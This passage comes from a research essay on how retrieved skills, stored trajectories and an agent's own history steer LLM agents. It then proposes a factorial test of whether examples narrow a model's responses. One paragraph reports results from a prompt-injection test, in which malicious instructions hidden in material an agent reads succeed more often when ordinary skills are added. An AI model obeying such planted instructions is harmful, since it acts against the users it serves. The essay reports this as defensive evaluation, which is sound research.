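Many newer agents have no fixed examples. Instead, software searches a memory of past tasks and adds whatever looks relevant to the prompt, often as a skill, a short written procedure that a model extracted from a successful trajectory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more closely a retrieved record matches the current task, the more closely the agent's output matches that record. This is partly desirable, since similar tasks often call for similar actions. But *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points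 out that a relevant memory that worked before can still be useless now. It adds that most systems pass memories to the agent without checking whether the assumptions behind those memories still hold.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, looked at cases where a task resembles a past success but requires a different tool. For instance, a skill for booking flights might come up when the user wants to cancel one. To measure the pull of the wrong tool, they took the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens at the moment when it starts to name a tool. The wrong-tool margin is

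$$m_{\text{wrong}} = \max_{y \in Y_{\text{wrong}}} \ell(y) \;-\; \max_{y \in Y_{\text{ctrl}}} \ell(y)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the score of token $y$. The set $Y_{\text{wrong}}$ contains the first tokens of tools that are similar to the right one but incorrect. The set $Y_{\text{ctrl}}$ contains the first token of the correct tool and the tokens with which the model would decline to use any tool. A positive margin means that the model prefers a wrong tool. At a temperature of 1, a margin of $m$ makes the likeliest wrong token $e^m$ times as probable as the likeliest acceptable one.

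The main measurements used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off:

| Memory in the prompt | Wrong-tool margin |
|---|---|
| None | 7.31 |
| Two skills | 10.71 |
| Two skills, lengthened with irrelevant text | 6.60 |
| Two skills, lengthened with more text about the procedure | 5.14 |
| Two skills that state their limits | 2.26 |

Lin and colleagues call the rise from 7.31 to 10.71 the skill imitation trap. The rise fits premise 4, because the model preferred an inapplicable tool more strongly when its prompt included past successes with such tools. But even at a margin of 7.31, the wrong token was already about 1,500 times as probable as the best acceptable one, compared with about 45,000 times at 10.71. In such a case, the skills would reinforce a mistake that the model was going to make anyway.

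Lin and colleagues included the prompts with added text to check that skills with stated limits did not help merely by being longer. Both kinds of added text brought the margin below its level with no skills. The same two skills could therefore strengthen or weaken the model's preference for the wrong tool, depending on the surrounding text. A simple account in which past successes always attract the model can't explain this.

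The stated limits are the conditions under which the skill applies, warning signs, actions to avoid and ways to recover from an error. Adding text about the procedure accounts for about two-thirds of the fall from 10.71 to 2.26, which leaves about a third for the limits themselves. Some of the limits came from failed tasks, so the agent also learned about failures that ordinary skills leave out.

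The researchers blocked the model's attention to the limits as it chose a tool, to test whether it was using them. The margin rose by 3.45, which undoes about 41% of the improvement over ordinary skills. The paper reports 69%, but this does not match its own margins. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the same intervention raised the margin by only 0.27.

### Average gains and hidden losses

The skills that made the wrong tool more attractive in those cases also made agents more successful overall. Lin and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions throughout a conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right.

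| Model | AppWorld, no skills | AppWorld, skills | AppWorld, skills with limits | BFCL, no skills | BFCL, skills | BFCL, skills with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 76.2 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 53.8 |

On AppWorld, ordinary skills raised every model's score, from 62.5% to 66.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 35.1% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The larger gain calls for some caution because, without skills, Qwen3.5-397B did far worse than Qwen3-32B, which is about a twefth of its size. The skills may have corrected some basic difficulty the larger model had with the environment.

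An average gain can hide losses on changed cases. Some BFCL requests leave out a necessary detail, which the agent should ask for before calling a function. On these requests, ordinary skills lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 44.5% to 40.0%, even though its overall BFCL score rose. Skills with limits brought accuracy on these requests back to 44.0%.

However, ordinary skills slightly improved Qwen3-32B's performance on the same requests. Both large models also did better with these skills when the function they needed was missing, another case where an agent must avoid using a similar but unsuitable tool. The clearest signs of harm on BFCL are the drops in the two smaller models' overall scores.

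Skills also made the smaller models easier to attack. In a test that hid malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, adding skills raised the attack success rate from 8.0% to 10.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 3.8% to 6.0% for Qwen3-14B. When the skills came with stated limits, the rates fell to 5.9% for Qwen3-8B and 3.0% for Qwen3-14B, both lower than without skills.

On AppWorld, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell to 60.1%, below its score with no skills, when the skills specified only when they apply. The warnings and recovery notes therefore seem to matter too. All four models ran without their reasoning mode, and a model that can reason before it acts might notice a mismatch without being told.

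### Stored trajectories and stored rules

A skill or rule is shorter than the trajectory behind it and easier to reuse, but whoever writes it has to judge which details matter. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents do better with the original records or with what a model inferred from them. They used three open models and three simulated environments: ALFWorld, an online shop and a set of elementary science experiments. Each agent added to its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks.

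The table shows final results averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment. ExpeL and AutoRefine are earlier methods that extract lessons or skills from past tasks, and AutoRefine also deletes those that seem unhelpful.

| Memory | Average success | Combinations in which it did worse than no memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 0 of 9 |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% | 0 of 9 |
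| Trajectories, rules and summaries | 49.3% | 1 of 9 |
| ExpeL | 45.0% | 3 of 9 |
| AutoRefine | 46.7% | 1 of 9 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 0 of 9 |

Agents with stored trajectories did better than agents with no memory in every combination. Stored rules usually helped too, but some systems that relied on them did worse than an agent with no memory. The worst was ExpeL with Llama-4-Scout, which completed 7.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory. Adding rules to the trajectories also lowered average performance.

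One possible reason is that a rule can lose the conditions that made it work. If an agent found a mug in a kitchen with an open cabinet, the rule "look for mugs in cabinets" leaves out the kitchen and the open door, which the trajectory includes. But the new tasks in this study came from the same environments as the old ones. The results show how well memory helps with new cases of a familiar kind, which is an easier test than premise 4 requires.

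The best method in the table kept only trajectories. For each new task, it retrieved similar ones and either showed them to the agent directly or had a model use them to write guidance for that task only. When Wang and colleagues stored this guidance for later tasks instead, success rates fell, apparently because advice written for one task was a poor guide to others. Llama-4-Scout's rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% in the online shop. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

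### How errors can return after deletion

Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent can also relearn a bad rule from trajectories that the rule shaped, a problem they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent stores the rule "search every cabinet before opening the fridge". It follows the rule in later tasks and still completes some of them, though slowly. When a model reads those trajectories to extract new lessons, it sees a long cabinet search in each one and writes the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the trajectories are still in memory.

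They break the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the records behind a new rule include a task in which the agent had a faulty rule in its prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a rule written from such records is itself faulty, and $\eta$ the probability that the system then stores it. The probability that a faulty rule enters memory by this route is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

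With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this happens 18% of the times a model writes a rule. A developer can reduce any of the three, for example by leaving out affected records or by checking each rule before storing it. Because $\alpha$ includes rules that would have been faulty anyway, the formula does not measure how much harm the old rule caused.

The direct evidence for error reproduction is only correlational. The researchers flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But rules about a difficult kind of task would tend to be flagged whether or not they were wrong, and so would later rules about the same kind of task. The harm from storing temporary guidance doesn't establish error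 reproduction either, since reusing the old guidance directly could have caused it.

A smaller experiment suggests that agents do not simply follow whatever is in memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks and completed 23% with no skills in memory, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. It completed about one task fewer with incorrect skills than with none.

### The case for past trajectories

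The gains from past trajectories can be much larger than the losses described so far. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt AppWorld tasks with different examples in its prompt, most of which were its own successful trajectories from a separate set of training tasks. They measured reliability as the percentage of tasks that the agent completed on repeated runs. They measured robustness by grouping three variants of the same task and counting the groups in which the agent completed all three.

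| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Reliability | Robustness | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed example, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One trajectory, chosen at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar trajectory | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two trajectories, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

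A random trajectory provided more than three-quarters of the total gain in completed tasks, so much of the benefit must come from what any successful trajectory shows, such as how to log in to an app or read its documentation. Careful selection mattered more for reliability and robustness. The method in the last row chooses two trajectories that together cover as much of the new task as possible, which is similar in aim to the diverse selection described earlier.

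The robustness result counts against a strong version of premise 4. An agent that copied its examples too literally should do badly when the details of a task change, but the agent tested here completed all three variants more than three times as often with the selected pair as with no examples. The variants are fairly mild changes, but the selected pair also helped in a harder set of tasks involving apps that none of the examples used, where it raised completion from 33.6% with the fixed example to 38.7%.

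A random trajectory helped a lot here, while ALFWorld agents given examples of the wrong type scored close to zero. This may be partly because an AppWorld agent can look up how each app works, so it can find out what the example doesn't show. GPT-4o is also newer than the models that Verma and colleagues tested. They never ran their agents without examples, so those agents might have done just as badly with none.

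None of this rules out the skill imitation trap. Gupta and colleagues did not build tasks that look like past successes but require something else, so their averages could include losses like those Lin and colleagues found in part of BFCL. An agent given good examples may perform much better overall but still be more easily misled when a new task closely resembles an old one.

### Agents that copy their own earlier steps

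As an agent works, its prompt fills up with its own actions, which can act as unintended examples. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) reports that when Manus, a commercial agent, reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. Ji says that this can lead it to drift, overgeneralise or make things up, and recommends varying the record slightly, with different templates, alternative phrasing and small changes in order or format.

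This is a developer's testimony, and Ji gives no figures for how often the problem occurs or how well the remedy works. Varying the phrasing should make it harder to copy exact words, but 20 reviews in different formats would still show the same sequence of actions.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) did measure something similar in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They ran agents in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks and an online shop, and varied how much of its own history each agent could see. In one condition, software let the history grow to 12 turns and then deleted all but the latest turn. The table gives average scores.

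| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Regular clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did better when they were given less of their history. In the maze, where an agent must stop repeating moves that lead nowhere, Qwen3-8B scored 74 with the last six turns and 39 with the full history. Replacing the old turns with a summary worked about as well as regularly clearing them for Qwen3-8B, and somewhat worse for the other two models. So the gain seems to come from removing the old turns rather than condensing them.

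A long history can cause problems other than copying, such as burying the relevant facts. Wan and colleagues try to separate copying from these problems by showing that the models attend strongly to the matching positions in their earlier responses. This fits the copying mechanisms described earlier but does not prove that copying caused the lower scores.

Removing history can also hurt performance. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on household tasks (62.0 against 52.5) and in the online shop (45.5 against 37.8), perhaps because it needed information from earlier turns. Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the record, so that the model is less likely to try them again. This agrees with part of Gumaan's experiment on failed tool calls, in which deleting the failures made a small model repeat them more often. A developer who trims the history to stop an agent from following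 a repetitive pattern could therefore make it more likely to repeat old mistakes.

### Correcting an old pattern after it fails

Relying on an old example may do no worse than slow an agent down if the agent can test its actions. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) examined an extreme case in which the meanings of all the actions had changed since the agent's records were made. An agent that adopted the old solutions without testing them succeeded 24.0% of the time. When it could make three small trials first, and used the old records to decide what to try, it succeeded 70.0% of the time.

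That is a large improvement, but an agent that ignored the old records and ran its own trials did better still, at 79.0%. The records pointed to actions that used to have the desired effect, and testing these used up trials. The old examples were a handicap mainly when trials were scarce. With six trials, both agents succeeded every time.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) provides evidence on a strong recent model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by acting. The agent played the 25 games in the public demonstration set. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that clears one level can fail on the next. The agent wrote scripts and notes as it played and kept them from level to level. Because these files record what worked before, they raise the same problem as few-shot examples,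 though they are not few-shot examples in the strict sense.

In one game, the player moves two markers together. The action that does this on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, then moves them together again on level 6. Wu and colleagues examined three runs with Claude Opus 5. In all three, the agent first used the level 4 direction on level 5, then noticed the failure and corrected it. In two runs, it rewrote its script so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and on level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only replaced the old direction with the new one, so it made the same mistake again on level 6.

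This is a small but clear instance of premise 4 in a capable model, which then recovered well enough that the old pattern did little lasting damage. The three runs cleared between 179 and 183 of the 183 levels and scored at least 96.9% on a measure that rewards clearing levels in few actions.

Wu and colleagues also tracked old scripts across seven runs with three different models. The agents never reused or rewrote 74% of the 2,319 scripts they had written before moving up a level. Dropping old methods is not necessarily a sign of healthy adaptation, since the weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, abandoned the most scripts (84–100%) and cleared the fewest levels. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 60–74%, and its runs were the only ones in which the agent reused any script across levels. This stronger model differed in its choice of what to keep. In one game, it kept five functions that described the general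 rules and replaced four that depended on the layout of the previous level.

The study did not compare these agents with ones that started each level without their old files, so it can't show whether the files helped or hindered overall. The result also depends on feedback. An agent learns that a direction has changed when a move fails, but a model that suggests another under-bed basket to a student who lives at home gets no such feedback unless somebody tests the idea and reports back.

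### Agents trained on past trajectories

When developers fine-tune a model on past trajectories instead of putting them in its prompt, the behaviour it learned from them may be harder to change. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, fine-tuned an agent on expert trajectories for finding objects in a house. They tested it in houses with a similar layout but the objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited rooms in a sequence it had learned in training.

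Over half of the agent's failures occurred on familiar routes, which suggests that it was not adapting to what it found. A familiar route isn't always a mistake, though, because similar houses may be worth searching in a similar order. Fine-tuning also wasn't the only cause of the repetition, since GPT-4o-mini was already repetitive before the researchers fine-tuned it. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct from one another, compared with 50% for the researchers' own method, which needs no further training. That method keeps a running estimate of where the object might be, updates it after each search and uses it to pick the next place to look.

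## How to test whether examples limit unanticipated responses

Adding examples to a prompt makes it longer, gives it a format, and supplies both information about what worked before and text that the model can copy. A test has to separate these changes and include cases where the old pattern fails as well as cases where it holds. A factorial design does this by testing every kind of prompt on every kind of case.

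### Five prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether showing a model three example ideas for dormitory storage limits what it proposes for commuting students. The researcher keeps the model and the request the same and changes only the material before the request.

| Condition | Material before the request | Explanation ruled out if the results differ from those with past examples |
|---|---|---|
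| No examples | None | The model would have responded this way anyway |
| Past examples | Three storage ideas that sold well | |
| Irrelevant text | Three museum catalogue entries of the same length and format | Any prompt of this length would have the same effect |
| Varied examples | A storage product, a study aid and a travel product that sold well | Any past successes would have the same effect |
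| Stated principle | "Earlier buyers liked cheap products that solved a daily problem" | Knowing in general terms what buyers liked would have the same effect |

The irrelevant text is necessary because prompt length alone can affect a model. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 12 open models using few-shot prompts five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. Random text of the same length changed the models' internal activity 11% to 79% as much as the real examples did.

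Random text is a crude control, as Ovcharov acknowledges, because it lacks the grammar and vocabulary of real examples. It may also lack their format, and format alone can narrow the output. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models gave the most varied responses when the prompt contained only a description of the task, and even a minimal dialogue format reduced the variety. Catalogue entries that name an object and one special feature, as the product ideas do, are therefore a better control than random text.

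A single comparison at one prompt length may not be enough. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) started with a prompt that contained a well-matched example and lengthened it by repeating that example or adding unrelated ones. Both changes improved performance at first, but as the prompt kept growing, performance fell below that of a prompt with no examples.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, used three of these conditions to evaluate 31 public skills for web development, which are instruction files that may include example code. A coding agent worked on 50 projects with no skill, with a relevant skill, or with an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length. Let $S$ be the percentage of tasks that the agent passed within two attempts. The effect of the relevant skill then splits into two parts:

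$$\underbrace{S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{irrelevant}} - S_{\text{none}}}_{\text{effect of length}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{irrelevant}}}_{\text{effect of content}}$$

The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Total | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
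| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Testing an irrelevant skill showed that the content of the skills was not to blame for all four losses. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder, the irrelevant skill did most or all of the same damage. Yang and Fan conclude that the content misled the other two models, but this is less certain. They consider the content effect for Claude Sonnet 4 too small to be reliable, and the one for GPT-5.1 was only 0.2 points worse. An irrelevant skill is also not quite neutral, since instructions for a different framework could themselves mislead an agent.

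The varied examples should come from the same collection as the past examples and have similar scores and lengths. Otherwise, differences in quality or length could be mistaken for an effect of variety. The principle can also repeat the theme of the past examples without giving the model a product to copy. For example, "Earlier buyers liked products that save space" would still favour storage. Testing one version of the principle with the theme and one without it would show whether the theme is enough to cause the effect. The researcher should write both versions before looking at the commuters' cases, because it would be easy to write a principle that happens to suit those cases.

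### Familiar and held-out cases

In an invented example, each case describes a student with a problem to solve. A response succeeds if a judge who doesn't know which prompt the model received decides that it proposes a product under $50 that solves the problem. The students in the familiar cases live in dormitories, like the people who bought the earlier products, while those in the held-out cases commute.

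Without examples, the model succeeds in 60% of familiar cases and 50% of held-out cases. With past examples, it succeeds in 80% of familiar cases. What this means for the argument depends on the held-out cases. Let $F$ be the success rate on familiar cases and $H$ the rate on held-out cases. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the examples:

$$I = (H_{\text{past}} - H_{\text{none}}) - (F_{\text{past}} - F_{\text{none}})$$

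| Held-out success with past examples | Change on familiar cases | Change on held-out cases | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | −10 | −30 | Constraint |
| 50% | +20 | 0 | −20 | Gain that does not transfer |
| 70% | +20 | +20 | 0 | General improvement |

A negative interaction shows only that the examples help less on held-out cases than on familiar ones. This can happen without the examples doing any harm, if the gain on familiar cases doesn't transfer. To support premise 4, a researcher has to show that the examples lower performance on held-out cases.

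The other conditions help to explain such a fall. Suppose held-out success is 40% with past examples, 48% with irrelevant text, 49% with varied examples and 53% with the stated principle. Length would then account for 2 of the 10 points lost and content for the other 8. Varied examples do almost no harm, so the problem would be how similar the past examples are to each other. The principle does better than no examples, which suggests that the earlier sales contain something useful for commuters but that three storage products convey it poorly.

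The held-out cases must come from a different data-generating process, not just from more dormitory residents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* likewise separates tests on held-out participants from tests on held-out experiments. Success in one new setting is still weak evidence. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues that success on a few selected kinds of new case does not establish that a model has learned a general rule. Failure in one new setting is weak evidence too, since commuters might be unusually hard to serve. A better test would use several settings drawn at random from a defined family, as Manning and Horton did with their games.

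### How many cases the test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ from separate sets of cases, the number of cases needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, the calculation is

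$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

The full design has five prompts and two kinds of case, so it needs 3,850 responses. Detecting smaller effects takes many more cases, about 1,560 per condition for a fall from 50% to 45%.

With 385 cases in each condition, the interaction has a standard error of about 4.8 points. An interaction of −20 points would therefore be highly significant even if the examples had done no harm on held-out cases. A result of 50% both with and without examples would not prove that they are harmless either, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a 7-point loss to a 7-point gain.

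The test needs fewer cases if every prompt is given the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference in score on each question instead of comparing two averages, because some questions are hard under any condition. If the scores with and without examples have a correlation of 0.5 across cases, about 193 cases are enough to detect the fall from 50% to 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes extensions of the paired test that are suitable for comparing all five prompts on the same cases.

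Asking for several responses to each case also helps. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Counting repeated answers to one case as separate cases would make the result look more precise than it is.

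Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study. Here it would also suppress the rare responses that the test is meant to find.

Comparing every condition with every other increases the risk of a false positive. A researcher can reduce this risk by naming one main comparison in advance, such as held-out success with and without past examples. The free software in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates statistical power and corrects for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to a published table of nine models' scores on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

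### Several sets of examples

The figure of 385 accounts only for uncertainty from the cases and the model's sampling. But the three storage ideas are also a sample, drawn from a larger collection of past successes. Another three might have a different effect, so a test with one set can only show the effect of that set.

Suppose that the effect on held-out success varies from set to set with a standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{set}}$, of 8 points. If the researcher divides $n$ cases equally among $G$ sets, the standard error of the average effect is

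$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{set}}^2}{G} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

With 385 cases, this comes to 8.8 points for one set and 4.4 points for ten. A fall of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with one set, however many cases the researcher added. With ten sets, about 770 cases per condition would restore power to 80%.

The order of the examples also matters. In *Order Matters* (2025), the choice of examples affected performance only about 14% more than their order did, though the difference was 46% in open-ended tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders of the same examples and found that results on reasoning tasks varied more as the number of examples grew, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite for classification. The simplest precaution is to reshuffle each set of examples for every case.

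A mixed-effects model can then analyse all the responses together. For a response to case $c$ with example set $s$, it takes the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{cs}}{1-p_{cs}} = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 N + b_3 E N + u_c + v_s E$$

Here $p_{cs}$ is the probability of success, $E$ is 1 if the prompt contains past examples, and $N$ is 1 if the case is held out. The terms $u_c$ and $v_s$ allow for hard cases and unusual example sets. The coefficient $b_3$ measures the interaction using odds, which can give slightly different results from percentage points. For example, rises from 60% to 80% and from 50% to 70% are both 20 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 and the second by 2.3. The researcher should decide beforehand which scale to use.

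### Measuring open-ended responses

Success rates are useful when a judge can tell whether a response solves a problem, but they do not show whether the model proposes the same few products to everyone. To measure that, the researcher needs to collect the same number of responses to a single request under each condition.

The most direct measure of the pull towards the examples is the distance from a response $y$ to the nearest example $x_i$:

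$$d(y) = \min_i\left[1 - \text{sim}(y, x_i)\right]$$

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings. The researcher should calculate this for the responses without examples too, using the same three storage ideas, because that gives the distance to expect when nothing pulls the model towards them. The reference examples must also stay the same throughout, since a response is likely to be closer to the nearest of twenty examples than to the nearest of three. The weakness of this measure is that distance has many causes. A response can be far from a laundry basket because it is original, because it is a dull idea for a different need, or because it makes no sense.

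Average pairwise similarity, which Terwiesch and colleagues used for GPT-4's product ideas, can't detect a move from one theme to another, and wording can distort it. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people's suggestions to eat fruit every day had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues estimate that using embeddings instead of categories made the gap in diversity between people and the model look two to three times as large.

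The choice of embedding can determine the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. An embedding designed for meaning gave nearly identical average distances for the two groups, 0.825 and 0.824. An embedding designed for style gave 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. Examples are supposed to make the format of product ideas more uniform, so researchers using an embedding that responds to style could mistake this intended benefit for a narrower range of ideas. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) reduced this problem by using creativity tests with short, structured answers, so that differences in sentence structure had less influence.

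Counting distinct clusters is easier to interpret. Software can group responses that lie close together, or a judge can label each one by the need it serves, as Deng and colleagues did with fitness products. The count depends on how fine the categories are, and it ignores how common each one is. A pool of 100 ideas with 20 of each of five kinds has five clusters, and so does a pool with 96 storage ideas and one each of four other kinds. The effective number of clusters corrects for this:

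$$K_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of responses in cluster $k$. It is 5 for the even pool and 1.25 for the lopsided one.

None of these measures shows whether an unusual idea is good. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates validity, the probability that a response is acceptable, from diversity, which it calculates only among acceptable responses. For product ideas, people should help decide what is acceptable.

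*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) shows how to collect blind human ratings. In 11,012 comparisons, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing chose between two ideas for the same brand. They did not know which models had produced the ideas, and the order was random. The best model's estimated chance of beating the worst was only 61%, a difference that a small panel would probably miss.

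People are also less reliable judges of variety than of quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters agreed less about the genre, tone and style of stories than about their quality. An AI judge matched the human labels for these features slightly better than the raters matched one another. But when Bhat and colleagues had AI judges choose the better marketing idea, the judges' rankings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with human rankings. It may therefore be reasonable to have a model sort ideas into categories and have people judge which ones are good.

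Automatic scores can also be higher simply because a response is longer. Haase and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the length of an idea and its originality score. If examples shorten responses, the responses could therefore appear less original, so the researcher should compare the scores of responses of similar length.

Using several measures guards against the faults of any one of them. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), novelty scores from an AI judge and from embeddings correlated at 0.91 across 60 experimental conditions. The measures agreed much less about which of ten responses to one prompt was the most novel, so they are better suited to comparing prompts than to finding a single unexpected idea.

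### Rare responses and unreachable ones

If an idea never appears in the output with examples, the examples may have made it impossible or merely rare. A response with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ independent samples with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose that, without examples, 2% of the model's ideas are about sharing lifts to campus. A set of 100 samples then has about an 87% chance of including at least one such idea. If the examples reduce the share to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 39%. Most sets of 100 would contain no such idea, although the model can still produce one.

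The researcher would need about 600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an idea with a probability of 0.5% at least once. Detecting a drop in probability from 2% to 0.5% with 80% power would take roughly 860 samples per condition. If an idea is absent from 100 samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3%. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples per prompt to capture exceptional responses, which is a sensible minimum for measuring the range of a model's output but far too few for ideas this rare.

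Examples alone should not make a response impossible, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. But many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which rules out any response that requires a discarded token. One such rule, min-p, drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's, for instance 5%. Suppose the token that would begin the lift-sharing idea has a probability of 2%. If the top token has 30%, the cutoff is 1.5% and the lift-sharing token is kept. If examples raise the top token to 60%, the cutoff becomes 3% and the lift-sharing token is dropped, even though its probability is still 2%.

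Removing the cutoff only partly solves the problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that acceptable tokens are scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking, so a looser cutoff lets in more good ideas but also more nonsense. They also found that this trade-off gets worse as a response gets longer. A researcher should therefore use the same cutoff in every condition, report it, and repeat the test without a cutoff if the system allows it.

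With an open model, researchers can calculate the probability of a particular response directly, without sampling. This works best for short answers. The wrong-tool margin of Lin and colleagues is a similar measurement for an agent's choice of tool. A product idea could be phrased in thousands of ways, and the calculation covers only one of them.

### Checking whether the effect is reversible

One check keeps the examples in the prompt and asks the model to depart from them. The same request should also go into the prompt without examples, because it can change the output by itself. Haase and colleagues found that telling models to avoid generic ideas made their ideas more original when the prompt contained no past work to imitate. In this invented example, the added instruction is to suggest a different kind of product from those that usually sell well, and the figures are the share of ideas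 that have nothing to do with storage:

| | Plain request | Request for a departure |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50% | 70% |
| Past examples | 20% | 65% |

The examples caused a drop of 30 points with the plain request and only 5 with the request for a departure. A result like this would mean that the examples mainly changed the model's default behaviour. If the drop stayed near 30 points even when the request asked for a departure, the constraint would be more serious, since a user could not remove it just by asking.

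The wording of the request may matter. Carichon and colleagues tested some prompts that had a model propose ideas, sort them into categories, and then propose new ideas outside those categories. A researcher could have the model sort the past examples instead, and then propose ideas outside their categories. The researcher should also check that the new ideas still suit commuters, because a model can follow the instruction by proposing something different but useless.

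The other check is to remove the examples and start a new session, which should restore the old output distribution. If it doesn't, the likely causes are practical, such as a memory feature that carries text between sessions or a model update during the experiment.

Removing the examples partway through a conversation or an agent's task is a more informative test. By then the prompt also contains the model's own responses, which may preserve the pattern after the examples are gone. The researcher can stop at a fixed point and continue in three ways: with everything kept, with only the examples deleted, and with both the examples and the responses deleted. If deleting only the examples changes little, but deleting both restores the variety, the model's earlier responses are maintaining the pattern.

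Ovcharov tried a more precise kind of removal, which left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to them when it chose an answer. Llama 3.3 70B had classified 58.3% of 204 news texts correctly without examples and 55.9% with them. With attention to the examples blocked, it reached 59.3%. That is a gain of only seven texts over the run with examples, though Ovcharov takes it as proof that the examples were harming the model. The method would be worth repeating on a larger test because it removes the examples' influence without changing the prompt's length.

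### Deciding in advance what counts as unanticipated

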